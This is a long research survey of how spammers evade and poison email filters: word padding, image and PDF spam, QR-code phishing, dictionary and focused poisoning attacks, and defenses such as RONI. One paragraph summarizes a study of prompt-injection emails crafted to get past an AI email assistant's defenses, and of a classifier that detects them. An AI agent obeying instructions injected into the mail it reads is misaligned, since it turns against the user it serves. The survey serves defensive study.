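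Lowd and Meek doubted that looking for lists of innocent words would work for long. A spammer could search the web for paragraphs rich in those words and paste them in, or use a program to build sentences around them. Some spammers were already using ordinary prose. A SpamBayes user wrote in *More on 'Spammer Attempts to Circumvent'* that, in a sample of 34,678 messages, those with long, coherent stories were the second most common type in the unsure folder.

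Counting sequences of words, as CRM114 does, makes padding harder because a spammer must not only find good words but also put them in an order that occurs in legitimate mail. Copied paragraphs could meet that requirement, but Wittel and Wu tested only jumbled words, so their result doesn't show how CRM114 would have handled copied paragraphs.

### Did spammers have the feedback they needed?

The shortest word lists came from attackers who could see the filter's verdicts, so the danger depends on whether real spammers could see them too. Web bugs, pictures that report to the spammer's server when fetched, were common. The spam that Malayter discussed in 2003 contained one to confirm that the address was in use. But Wittel and Wu noted that a web bug shows only that something fetched the picture. The user could have opened the message in the spam folder. The spammer also has to keep a server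 running to receive the reports.

Graham-Cumming argued that an operator can easily defeat active attacks by blocking remote pictures, failure reports and error messages during the connection. This is reasonable advice for a filter trained on one person's mail, but legitimate senders then no longer learn that their messages were lost.

Keeping spammers from learning which messages get through is much harder on a large shared service, because a spammer can open an account, send messages to it and look in the inbox. Lowd and Meek's attacks assume this kind of access, and their filters were the same for every Hotmail user, so words found with one account would work against every other. Sending 62,000 queries would cost between $2 and $12 at the prices Graham and Garfinkel reported. Checking the results and avoiding notice would be harder.

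Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many for getting past a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. They also considered adding deliberate errors to a filter's answers, but an attacker could repeat each query and average the results, and ordinary users would suffer from the extra mistakes.

Spammers could therefore have obtained the feedback, at least from the big providers, but none of these researchers caught a spammer using it for such a search. The padding they found in real mail was mostly random words and copied text. A word list also stops being useful once the filter retrains on messages that contain it, so a spammer would have to keep searching.

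### Padding and rewriting against newer filters

Later filters based on neural networks use word order and context, but innocent words can still cause them to misclassify spam. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to recognize spam. They chose good words by attacking a separate linear classifier, then added these words to spam in various places and also worked them into sentences.

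Both models missed all the spam when the added words or sentences came first, and 27 to 53 percent when they came after the opening sentence. Padding at the end of the Enron messages had little effect, raising the share of missed spam from 0.9 to 3.5 percent without padding to 1.5 to 5.4 percent with it.

The models read only the first 32 word pieces of each message, so padding at the beginning probably pushed most of the spam past that limit, and padding at the end often fell past it too. This is a simpler explanation of the result than Tang and Li's, which is that language models use earlier text to interpret what follows. The Enron word list also included "kaminski" and "enrononline", which identify one company's mail and would be useless against most other people's filters. The experiment is better evidence of the danger of reading only the start of a message than of a general weakness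 in language models.

Removing spammy words can work better than replacing them. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six neural filters on the Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin and TREC 2007 collections. They used one filter to score individual words, then changed the words it considered most typical of spam. The table shows how many of 3,247 Enron-Spam messages four of the filters let through. (The paper labels these errors false positives, but its explanation describes spam that the filters mistook for ham.)

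| Filter | Original | Synonyms | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which reads words in sequence | 39 | 228 | 2,333 |
| LSTM with attention | 34 | 158 | 1,312 |
| Convolutional network | 40 | 173 | 1,497 |
| Dense network | 37 | 199 | 1,375 |

Hotoğlu and colleagues considered the effect of replacing words with synonyms small, partly because many words had none. Even so, it let four to six times as much spam through. Deleting words had a far larger effect, and deleting words chosen with the LSTM's scores also worked against the other filters. But a spammer who deletes the words most indicative of spam may also delete the offer. Graham had counted on this limit in 2002.

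A newer kind of filter protects AI assistants that can read and act on a user's mail from emails containing attackers' instructions. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) studied messages that participants in a public challenge had written to get past such an assistant's defenses. They trained a linear classifier on words and word pairs to predict which messages would succeed. When they chose training and test messages at random, its F1 score was 0.82. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of successful messages found with the share of alarms that were correct. The score fell to 0.46 when they trained the classifier on the challenge's first phase and tested it on the second.

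## Reading spam sent as pictures

A spammer who deletes the telltale words from a message usually deletes the offer too. Image spam avoids this problem by drawing the text into a picture. Most mail programs display an attached picture automatically, so the recipient can still read the offer, while the filter receives a picture file with no words stored as text.

Many senders also added innocent text. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) gives an example in which the picture held the whole message and the subject and body held only filler. With the invented filter, whose threshold is 3, the loan offer scores 4.5 as text and 0 as a picture. Typing "meeting" under the picture lowers the score to −2.5.

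### How much spam came as pictures

Most published figures came from companies that sold filters. IronPort's counts appeared in ClickZ's *New Image-Based Spam* (2006), the Mail & Guardian and Stone's *Spam Doubles, Finding New Ways to Deliver Itself* (2006). McAfee's appeared in iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006*. Symantec's appeared in its own *Spam Monthly Report, June 2007* (2007) and in SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*. Two counts in the table came from Fumera and colleagues, who did not sell filters, and the last came from *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* by Wang, Irani and Pu (2013).

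| Mail counted | Share of spam with pictures |
|---|---|
| IronPort | 1% in June 2005, 12% in June 2006, 25% in October 2006, 25–45% by December 2006 |
| McAfee | 30% at the start of 2006, 65% at the end |
| Symantec | 52% in January 2007, 37% in March, 27% in April, 16% in May, 8% in July |
| Fumera and colleagues' own mail | 4% from October 2004 to August 2005, 25% from April to August 2006 |
| SpamArchive, a public collection donated by users | 9% in 2005, 17% from January to June 2006 |
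| Wang, Irani and Pu's archive | Always under 5% from 1998 to 2013 |

The companies agreed that image spam grew quickly in 2006 but disagreed about how much of it there was. McAfee's figure for the start of that year was more than twice IronPort's figure for June.

Wang, Irani and Pu analyzed 5.1 million spam messages that Bruce Guenter had collected at honeypot addresses. One of his traps accepted mail for any address at its domain, and in 2006 it received a flood of spam, most of it duplicates. If that flood was mostly text, it would have hidden a rise in image spam at his other addresses. But Guenter stopped using the trap after 2006, so it can't explain the low count in 2007.

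Counting attachments also misses pictures that a mail program fetches from a website. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) examined the same archive for 2003 to 2018 and found that 1.26 million of its 3.3 million HTML messages used remote content. Some of that content would have been logos and web bugs, so the number of advertisements is unknown. Symantec noticed more spam with linked pictures in the spring of 2007. But in 2006 IronPort told ClickZ that the pictures came inside the messages, so links probably explain little of the gap for that year.

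The rest of the gap may reflect differences in the spam each collection received. Guenter's traps may have been missing from the address lists that image spammers used. SpamArchive could overrepresent image spam if users mostly donated messages that had got past their filters. The increase in Fumera and colleagues' own mail is good evidence that the wave of image spam reached ordinary mailboxes, but none of these collections is a random sample of the world's spam.

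### The stock promotion business

IronPort said in UPI's *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006) that most image spam promoted stocks. According to MPR News' *Spammers turn to stocks* (2006), experts believed that spammers bought shares in a tiny company, sent millions of messages predicting that the price would soar, and sold when it rose. Even a few new investors can push up the price of such a stock, and those who buy late can lose heavily.

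At Graham's best response rate of 15 per million, a mailing to 10 million people would find 150 buyers. If each spent $1,000, they would put $150,000 into a company whose shares might hardly trade on a normal day. (The $1,000 is an invented figure, and the experts' account is an explanation of the business rather than a measurement of its effect on prices.)

Stock promotions suited pictures because the recipient needed only the company's name or trading symbol. Spam selling pills usually had to include a link to a shop, and a filter could look up that link in a blocklist. Stock spam didn't need a link or a reply address because its victims bought through their own brokers. Image spam also advertised medicines, cheap software and Swiss watches, according to Kaspersky (2006). Pinsent Masons' *Image spam and how to fight it* describes stock spam in which an extra picture flashed the word "buy"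 for a split second.

McAfee estimated that the pictures made messages three to four times as large as text spam, while IronPort put the figure at more than seven times. Since spammers sent most of their mail from hijacked computers, other people paid for most of the extra traffic.

### Fingerprints and random dots

Some commercial filters stored a fingerprint of each known spam picture and blocked exact copies. Spammers defeated this the way they had defeated checksums of text, by making every copy slightly different. Their software added random dots and varied the size, colors, background and font. In the first half of 2006, Kaspersky found pictures rotated by random angles, and others cut into pieces that the mail program put back together. IronPort, which was selling a newer filter, estimated that 78 percent of image spam got past older ones.

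A filter can tolerate random dots if it compares pictures less exactly. Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) describes a method based on color histograms, which record how many pixels of each color a picture contains. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and a spammer changes 100 of them. The checksum changes completely, but 99 percent of the pixels keep their color, so the histograms are very similar. The comparison has to be loose enough to ignore the dots but strict enough to tell the spam from a legitimate picture with similar colors.

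### Reading the text in the picture

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into text. An early SpamAssassin plug-in used it to search pictures for keywords from a list. A match added 3 points to the message's score, and SpamAssassin's usual threshold for spam was 5.

Fumera and colleagues passed the recovered text to a statistical filter instead. They extracted the text with commercial OCR software and trained the filter, a support vector machine, only on ordinary text from subjects and message bodies, which kept misread words out of its vocabulary. They tested it on spam from their own mailboxes and SpamArchive and on legitimate mail from the Enron collection, always training on older messages than they tested on.

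The table shows the share of image spam that the filter missed when it used 20,000 features. The two limits are the highest false positive rates the researchers allowed when setting the threshold.

| Text the filter used | Own mail, 5% limit | Own mail, 1% limit | SpamArchive, 5% limit | SpamArchive, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | 7.7% | 36.9% | 4.7% | 30.0% |
| Subject, body and picture | 3.8% | 25.3% | 2.9% | 25.0% |
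| Picture only | 4.8% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 22.9% |

The filter caught most of these messages even without reading the pictures, because many also had recognizable sales talk in the body. Reading the pictures helped most at the stricter limit, which is closer to what an operator would want. At that limit, using only the picture's text worked better than adding it to the body text, probably because this ignored the innocent filler in the body.

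Mistakes by the OCR software did little harm. When the researchers typed out the text by hand, the results were about the same and sometimes slightly worse. Some of the words the software misread were financial terms that also occurred in Enron's legitimate mail, so reading them correctly made the spam look more like that mail.

None of the legitimate emails in this test contained pictures, so the experiment could not measure how often the method would block such emails because of a picture. The spam also dated from before distorted text in pictures became common. Fumera and colleagues expected spammers to start distorting the text, and spammers soon did.

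### Noise, tilted text and animation

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well distortion worked against SpamAssassin's keyword plug-in. They took 1,779 real image spams and replaced the pictures with their own versions of a stock advertisement. At first the text was clean, and the plug-in recognized every copy. The researchers then imitated three of the spammers' methods, increasing the distortion in steps but keeping the text readable for people:

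- giving the text and background random colors
- moving letters up and down over a background of colored shapes
- drawing lines in the background color across the text to break up the letters.

At the highest level of distortion, the plug-in recognized about 66 percent of the pictures with shifted letters and none of those distorted in the other two ways. With all its other checks switched on, SpamAssassin still caught 75 to 90 percent of the messages, because it could use evidence outside the picture.

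Biggio and colleagues also tested the original pictures, adding 253 messages that had several pictures each. This table shows the share of spam that SpamAssassin caught.

| Checks switched on | Without OCR | With OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Basic rules and network checks | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Basic rules and word statistics | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| All of these | 80.8% | 86.8% |

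With everything switched on, the plug-in recognized about 25 percent of the spam, but other checks had already caught most of those messages. Word statistics helped far more, even though the advertisements were in pictures. Some of that benefit may be an artifact of the training mail, because the spam came from the researchers' mailboxes and the legitimate mail from Enron. The experiment measured how much spam SpamAssassin caught but not its false positives.

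Spammers also made recognition harder with animated pictures and pictures with several layers, which can split the text so that no single frame or layer contains the whole message. McAfee reported a growing number of both. Distorting the text is less useful for phishing, in which the sender poses as a bank or other trusted organization, because such a message has to look clean. Biggio and colleagues therefore thought OCR would remain useful against phishing.

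### Judging a picture without reading it

OCR also took a lot of computing power. Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition* reported that many network administrators had restricted messages with pictures, which made email less useful for everybody. Fumera and colleagues suggested that a filter could save time by reading a picture only when faster checks had not shown whether the message was spam, and by storing the text so that it didn't have to read identical copies again.

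Another approach was to classify pictures by simple properties. OCRtext, a SpamAssassin plug-in, checked a picture's text, file size and ratio of width to height. In 2007, Mark Dredze and colleagues proposed fast classifiers for image spam, with an algorithm for choosing simple features. Such features take little time to compute, but a spammer can change a picture's size or shape without making it harder to read.

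Wang, Josephson and colleagues observed in *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection* (2007) that a spammer's software usually made a whole batch of pictures from one design, so the pictures differed only in their random changes. Their system let ordinary filters catch some of the batch, then used several kinds of image comparison to find the rest. A completely new design could therefore get through until another filter caught an example.

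A filter can also treat the distortion as evidence of spam, much as Graham's filter treated "V1agra" as stronger evidence than "Viagra". Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, looked for signs that someone had tried to make the text unreadable to OCR software. A spammer must then choose between clean text, which the software can read, and distorted text, which the detector may notice. Biggio and colleagues recommended combining such detectors with OCR and running the slowest checks last.

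When Biggio's group began this work, there was no standard collection of distorted spam pictures, so researchers tested their methods on different sets of mail. Biggio, Fumera and Roli later compared several of the methods on the same public data in *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (2011).

### PDF files and the end of the wave

As image spam declined in 2007, some spammers moved their pictures into PDF files, which a filter that examined only attached pictures would miss. ITWeb's *Spam on the rise* (2007) reported Symantec's estimate that PDF files made up nearly 20 percent of spam at their peak in early August and less than 1 percent by the end of the month. Computerworld New Zealand's *PDF spam levels plummet* reported that Sophos put the peak at nearly 30 percent on August 7, when a huge mailing promoted shares in Prime Time Group. Google's *1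 billion messages not served* (2007) described spam in documents, spreadsheets, password-protected files and an audio file that promoted a stock.

Better filters may have helped end the wave, though the decline began early in 2007, before the near-duplicate detector was published at that year's Conference on Email and Anti-Spam in August. Commercial filters may have used similar methods sooner, since Virus Bulletin described color matching in December 2006. SpamAssassin's results suggest that many pictures were still getting through. Even with OCR, it missed 13 percent of the spam that Biggio and colleagues had received up to February 2007.

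Spammers may also have found something that worked better than pictures. Symantec's estimate of spam's share of email stayed between about 65 and 70 percent from May to August, so spammers had changed their messages rather than stopped sending them. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reported that text and HTML spam had replaced pictures. Short messages with links are also much smaller than those with pictures.

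Poor sales are a plausible explanation for the decline of PDF spam. In Dark Reading's *PDF Spam Declines Sharply* (2007), Sophos asked whether the format was not working for spammers. A picture appears as soon as the recipient opens the message, but a PDF usually requires another click on a file from a stranger. The speed of the decline also suggests that a few large mailings accounted for much of the total. If so, one or two spammers could have ended the PDF wave by deciding to stop, without any change in filters.

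### QR codes in 2025 and 2026

Phishing emails now hide links in pictures such as QR codes. A QR code is a square pattern that stores data, often a web address, for a phone's camera to read. *ALFA* (2026), a proposal for detecting malicious codes, notes that these links can get past filters that check only addresses written as text. Scanning the code also moves the recipient from a work computer to a phone, which may lack the employer's protection against dangerous websites. ESET's *How QR-code phishing can slip past corporate security measures* (August 2026) called the technique a popular alternative to traditional phishing, and Europa Press' *El 'quishing' gana terreno* (September 2026) reported that it was gaining ground.

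A filter can find the code, decode it and check the address like any other link. This should be easier than reading distorted text, because the attacker needs the code to be machine-readable. Decoration can still be a problem if a phone can read a decorated code that the filter's software can't, so *ALFA* examines colored and decorated codes.

Some researchers try to classify a QR code without decoding it. *QRïS* (2025) describes a method that computes 24 features from the arrangement of a code's black and white squares, and data sets of 400,000 samples, half from legitimate codes and half from phishing. The arrangement depends on the address, so it may contain useful clues, such as the address's length. But an attacker can change the pattern by choosing a different address, and the pattern doesn't show what is on the website.

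## Protecting a filter that learns from incoming mail

Operators usually respond to a new disguise or kind of padding by retraining the filter on recent mail. But strangers write much of that mail, so retraining on it lets them write part of the training set. The damage from such poisoning appears later, when the filter classifies other mail.

Careful labeling doesn't prevent this. A user is right to report an unsolicited message as spam even if it is full of ordinary words, but the filter then records that all of those words occurred in a spam message.

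### How a correct label raises the wrong scores

SpamBayes' raw score for a word is b / (b + g), where b is the share of spams that contain the word and g is the share of hams that do. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spams and 5,000 hams, and then learns from 100 more spams that each contain a whole dictionary.

| Word | Hams containing it | Spams containing it, before and after | Raw score, before and after |
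|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 20 | 1, then 101 | 0.05, then 0.83 |
| Common | 200 | 10, then 110 | 0.05, then 0.35 |

For the uncommon word, b rises from 1/5,000 to 101/5,100, or about 0.020, while g stays at 20/5,000, or 0.004. Both words started as equally good evidence of ham, but only the uncommon one becomes evidence of spam. Its score passes 0.5 after 20 attack messages, compared with 198 for the common word. The score of a word new to the filter rises from a neutral 0.5 to 0.995 after all 100 attack messages, even with Robinson's adjustment for rare words.

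Poisoning therefore works best on words for which the filter has little data. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, described how a spammer could exploit this with a word about to enter the news. Someone could have filled spam with "Fahrenheit" shortly before Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* came out, and filters might then have blocked mail about the film.

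### Common words in every spam

In 2004, Stern and colleagues tested what would happen if all spam contained ordinary vocabulary. They added random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to every spam message in the Ling-Spam collection, two in the subject line and 100 in the body. They used the padded spam both to train and to test a naive Bayes filter.

Precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, fell from 84.7 to 67.1 percent. In a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, this means the filter blocked about 235 legitimate messages instead of about 87. A version that ignored uninformative words did better, but its precision also fell, from 94.5 to 84.5 percent.

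The poisoned filter also caught every spam, while the original had missed about two. Padding made spam easier to catch once the filter had learned from it, as random words had in the Hotmail test. Stern and colleagues therefore thought the attack would require all the most active spammers to cooperate. Any spammer who left the words out would get more mail delivered than the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They also expected the attack to work slowly against filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail.

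One proposed defense was to pull a word's score toward 0.5 if a stranger could easily guess that the recipient used it. The filter would then rely more on names and personal interests. Its proposers did not test this defense, and it would give little protection against an attacker who knew the recipient's business.

### A hundred messages the size of a dictionary

A single attacker can manage without cooperation by putting far more words into each message. Nelson and colleagues tested this in 2008. They assumed that the attacker could get messages into the victim's training set, which they called the contamination assumption. In their tests, the attacker could write any message body but could not choose the headers, and the victim always labeled the attack messages as spam. An organization that retrains every week on all its mail would meet the contamination assumption. So might a user who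 trains only on the filter's mistakes, if the attack messages get past the current filter.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 collection, half of them spam. Then they added 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the training set, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet discussions. The filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would gain nothing from such a filter. The spammer would benefit when users switched it off and saw all their spam.

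Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral dissertation, repeated the experiment with more word lists.

| Contents of each attack message | Ham misclassified with 101 attack messages |
|---|---|
| English dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |

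The longer Usenet list worked better than the dictionary because it contained slang and common misspellings. About 26,600 of its words occurred in the test collection, compared with 16,100 of the dictionary's. The last row is a worst case, since nobody could send a message containing every possible token.

The attack was larger than the figure of 1 percent suggests. In the 2008 experiment, 204 of the Usenet messages held 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. At eight characters per word, 101 of them would come to about 73 megabytes. Sending that much to a million people with personal filters would take about 73 terabytes, and every other spammer would also benefit when those people gave up on filtering. A large provider's shared filter is a single target, but it learns from so much mail that 1 percent is a very large number of messages.

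An operator can also refuse to learn from very long messages. Fewer than 1 percent of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, although its makers had removed many attachments. Nelson objected that an attacker could divide the dictionary among several messages. But with a limit of 5,000 tokens, each copy of the 90,000-word list would need 18 messages, so 101 copies would need 1,818. An operator is much more likely to notice that many messages, about 15 percent of the resulting training set, than 101.

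Nelson and colleagues expected similar attacks to work against Bogofilter and SpamAssassin's learning component, which use nearly the same formula, though SpamAssassin's hand-written rules would limit the damage. A later paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended poisoning to support vector machines, one of the methods that had led the 2007 TREC tests. In this attack, the attacker knows the filter's training data.

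### Blocking one expected message

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to make the filter block a particular message that the victim has not yet received. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a dishonest contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Once the filter has learned from this spam, it may send the bid to the spam folder.

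To test this, the researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages and 300 attack messages. They describe the attack messages as 16 percent of the original training set, but 300 is 6 percent of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

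The attacker doesn't need to guess most of the words, because the guessed words' scores rise sharply while the others' fall only slightly. The attack messages can be of ordinary length, so a size limit would not stop them. The contractor needs to know something about the bid, but companies in the same business often do, and bids may follow a standard template.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

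Nelson and colleagues' main defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new message would affect the filter before letting the filter learn from it.

1. Draw a small training set and a separate test set from mail with known labels.
2. Train one filter on the small training set, and another on the same set plus the new message.
3. Compare how many test messages each filter gets right.
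4. Repeat with other random sets and average the results.
5. If the new message does too much harm, keep it out of the real training set.

In the 2008 test, the researchers used 20 training messages and 50 test messages, and repeated the comparison five times. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught all the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary spams.

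The dissertation describes a larger test, with training sets of 100 messages. RONI again caught every dictionary message. When 1 percent of Usenet attack messages was added to a training set of about 1,000, the filter correctly classified 95 percent of ham with RONI and 47 percent without it.

The defense failed against the focused attack. A dictionary message harms many kinds of ham, including some in the test set, but a focused message harms one future email that the test set probably doesn't resemble. This table shows how many targets SpamBayes still classified as ham.

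| Share of the target's tokens the attacker knew | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even when the attacker knew every token, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages.

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3 percent of harmless messages, and the share of ham that the filter classified correctly fell from 97 to 95 percent. The share of spam it caught rose from 80 to 87 percent, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes a filter worse. Training several filters for every incoming message also takes a lot of computing power. Nelson warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which an operator most wants the filter to learn from, because they can resemble ham more than they resemble old spam.

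### Moving the thresholds

The second defense leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusts the thresholds to the new scores. Suppose a dictionary attack raises the score of typical ham from 0.05 to 0.93 and that of typical spam from 0.95 to 0.99. SpamBayes' usual spam threshold of 0.9 would then block both, but a threshold of 0.96 would still separate them.

To find such thresholds, Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the training set and scored the other half. For each possible threshold t, they computed

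g(t) = spams scoring below t / (spams scoring below t + hams scoring above t)

g(t) is the share of the errors at threshold t that are missed spams. It is close to 0 when the threshold is very low and close to 1 when it is very high. In one version, the filter called a message ham if it scored below the point where g was 0.05, spam if it scored above the point where g was 0.95, and unsure in between. The other version used 0.10 and 0.90.

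The filter then never classified ham as spam in the dictionary attacks, and it labeled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it also labeled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1 percent of the training set. Users would not have lost ham to the spam folder, but they would have had to sort nearly all their spam by hand.

### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

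People in the filtering business had argued about poisoning for years before these experiments, partly because they used the phrase "Bayesian poisoning" for evading filters with innocent words as well as for poisoning itself. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that vendors' opinions matched their commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.

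Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack, meant to weaken all the evidence of spam at once. If a word occurs in 400 of 4,000 spams, its share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent when the filter learns from another 4,000 spams that don't contain it. He sent a naive Bayes filter spams whose bodies held a single random eight-letter string, with headers copied from a real spam so that the filter would classify them as spam. The filter learned automatically from every message, using its own classifications as labels.

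After 341,700 of these one-word messages, 101 of 3,417 real spams got through, compared with about 7 before the attack. The attack took about 3,600 messages for each additional spam delivered. An operator could defeat it by deleting rare words from the filter's database or by not training the filter on its own classifications.

Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The dictionary attack of 2008 needed far fewer messages, but RONI and limits on message length suggest it was defeatable too. The focused attack fits his conclusion less well, since it took little effort and neither of Nelson and colleagues' defenses solved it.

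### Looking for poisoning in real mail

The developers of open-source filters were interested in the 2008 paper but not alarmed. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer who had worked on the 2004 experiment with Stern, told the SpamBayes mailing list about it in *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008). He wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the experiment. He wondered how large the messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens a filter learns from each one. He also thought RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

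Mason's experience is good evidence that no spammer was sending dictionaries to millions of people. It is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, which might consist of a few hundred messages to one company.

Nelson's dissertation reproduces four emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010 and that look like poisoning. They contain no advertisement, and three of them are strings of mostly rare words such as "bladderwort" and "chemisorb". Nelson considered them strong evidence of possible attacks, but had not seen them in the numbers needed to poison Gmail, Hotmail or Yahoo Mail. The emails could also be ordinary spam, sent by software that failed to attach the picture or link and left only the padding.

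The clearest evidence of poisoning involves false labels at large webmail services. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail's sender ratings and learned rules relied heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Many users rarely or never did so, while spammers were creating thousands of accounts. Attenberg and colleagues (2009) warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that spammers could use such accounts to mislabel their own mail.

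Under SpamBayes' formula, false reports can turn a spammer's link into evidence of ham. Suppose the link has occurred in 50 of 5,000 spams and no ham, so its raw score is 1. If the spammer's accounts report 200 copies of a message containing it as "not spam", the score falls to 0.21. Nelson and colleagues excluded such labels from their 2008 experiments but noted that they would allow more powerful attacks. False reports also suit spammers better than dictionary attacks do, because the benefit goes to the spammer who makes them.

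By 2011 spammers were casting false "not spam" votes on a large scale. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of reports from a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept the sending addresses in use for longer. They looked for clusters of accounts that behaved alike and identified 1.1 million accounts as possibly hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent.

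Gmail faced the same tactic years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how much spam got through as a result, so his report is evidence that spammers tried to poison the filter, but not that they succeeded.

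A spammer may also be able to get honest users to mislabel messages. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that puts spam in the inbox. As the dissertation describes it, the spammer sends harmless text, such as a newspaper article, with the same headers as the planned spam. Some recipients may treat it as ham or not bother to report it, so the filter learns to associate those headers with ham. When such messages made up 1 percent of the training set, SpamBayes failed to classify more than 80 percent of the spammer's later mail as spam, up from about 10 percent. The experiment assumed that the victim trained the filter on all the harmless messages as ham, which not every user would do.

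A large service has a related problem even without an attack. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, the remaining copies could enter the training data as ham. To reduce this risk, Google used rules of thumb when choosing training messages.

Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or IP addresses can supply. If each account could contribute only one example, the spammer in the link example would need 200 accounts. That makes the attack harder, though not by much for someone who controls many thousands of hijacked accounts. Bursztein also advised running each new version of a filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Like RONI, these checks are meant to catch harm before it reaches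 users, but they test a whole new filter at once, which takes much less computing than testing every message. However, they would probably miss a focused attack, since a fixed test set is unlikely to contain anything like the one email the attacker wants to block.

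## Tracking how spam changes in response to filters

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. In April 2003, sellers used spam to advertise playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. Fawcett (2003) observed in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that the campaign soon ended and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful for identifying spam. He also counted words in one person's spam for each week of 2002 and tested for sudden increases. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" all jumped in the same week, and "christmas" jumped late in the year, while "free" and "click" kept coming back.

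Researchers call this kind of change concept drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses the term adversarial drift for changes that depend on the classifier in use, because attackers study how it behaves and adjust to it. Retraining on recent mail is enough if spam changes independently of the filter, but if spammers are responding to the filter, each improvement becomes less effective over time, and keeping its details secret may make it last longer.

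Splitting the word "mortgage" with an invisible comment does nothing for the reader, so a spammer would do it only to get past a filter. But that doesn't show which filter the spammer was trying to evade, or how quickly spammers react to a new one. To learn that, a researcher needs to know when a filter began to detect a trick and whether the trick then became rarer. A better test would be to add a rule at randomly chosen providers and compare the spam they later receive with the spam received by other providers. Researchers who worked from archives of old spam couldn't run that experiment, so they had to rely on the apparent purpose of a change and its timing.

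### Hotmail in 2003 and 2004

*Trends in Spam Products and Methods* (Hulten, Penta and colleagues, 2004) compared two samples of Hotmail spam collected about a year apart. Volunteers had labeled the mail, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments. The figures below come from notes on Hulten's talk published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind SpamAssassin.

| | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam selling Viagra and similar products | 17% | 34% |
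| Spam selling graphic pornography | 13% | 7% |
| Average number of evasion tricks per message | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Spam with innocent links added | none | 10% |

The first two rows seem to show ordinary changes in what spammers sold. The last row is good evidence of a response to filters, because a buyer has no use for a link to an unrelated, respectable website. The note-taker guessed that spammers were trying to defeat SURBL, a blocklist of websites advertised in spam.

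The rise in tricks per message is harder to interpret. If people selling pills used more tricks than people selling pornography, the average would have risen even if no spammer had changed methods. The rise also seems to conflict with Graham-Cumming's finding that a growing share of spam used no tricks, but both could be right if fewer spammers used tricks and those who did used more of them. The two collections of spam may also have differed.

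### Which tricks lasted

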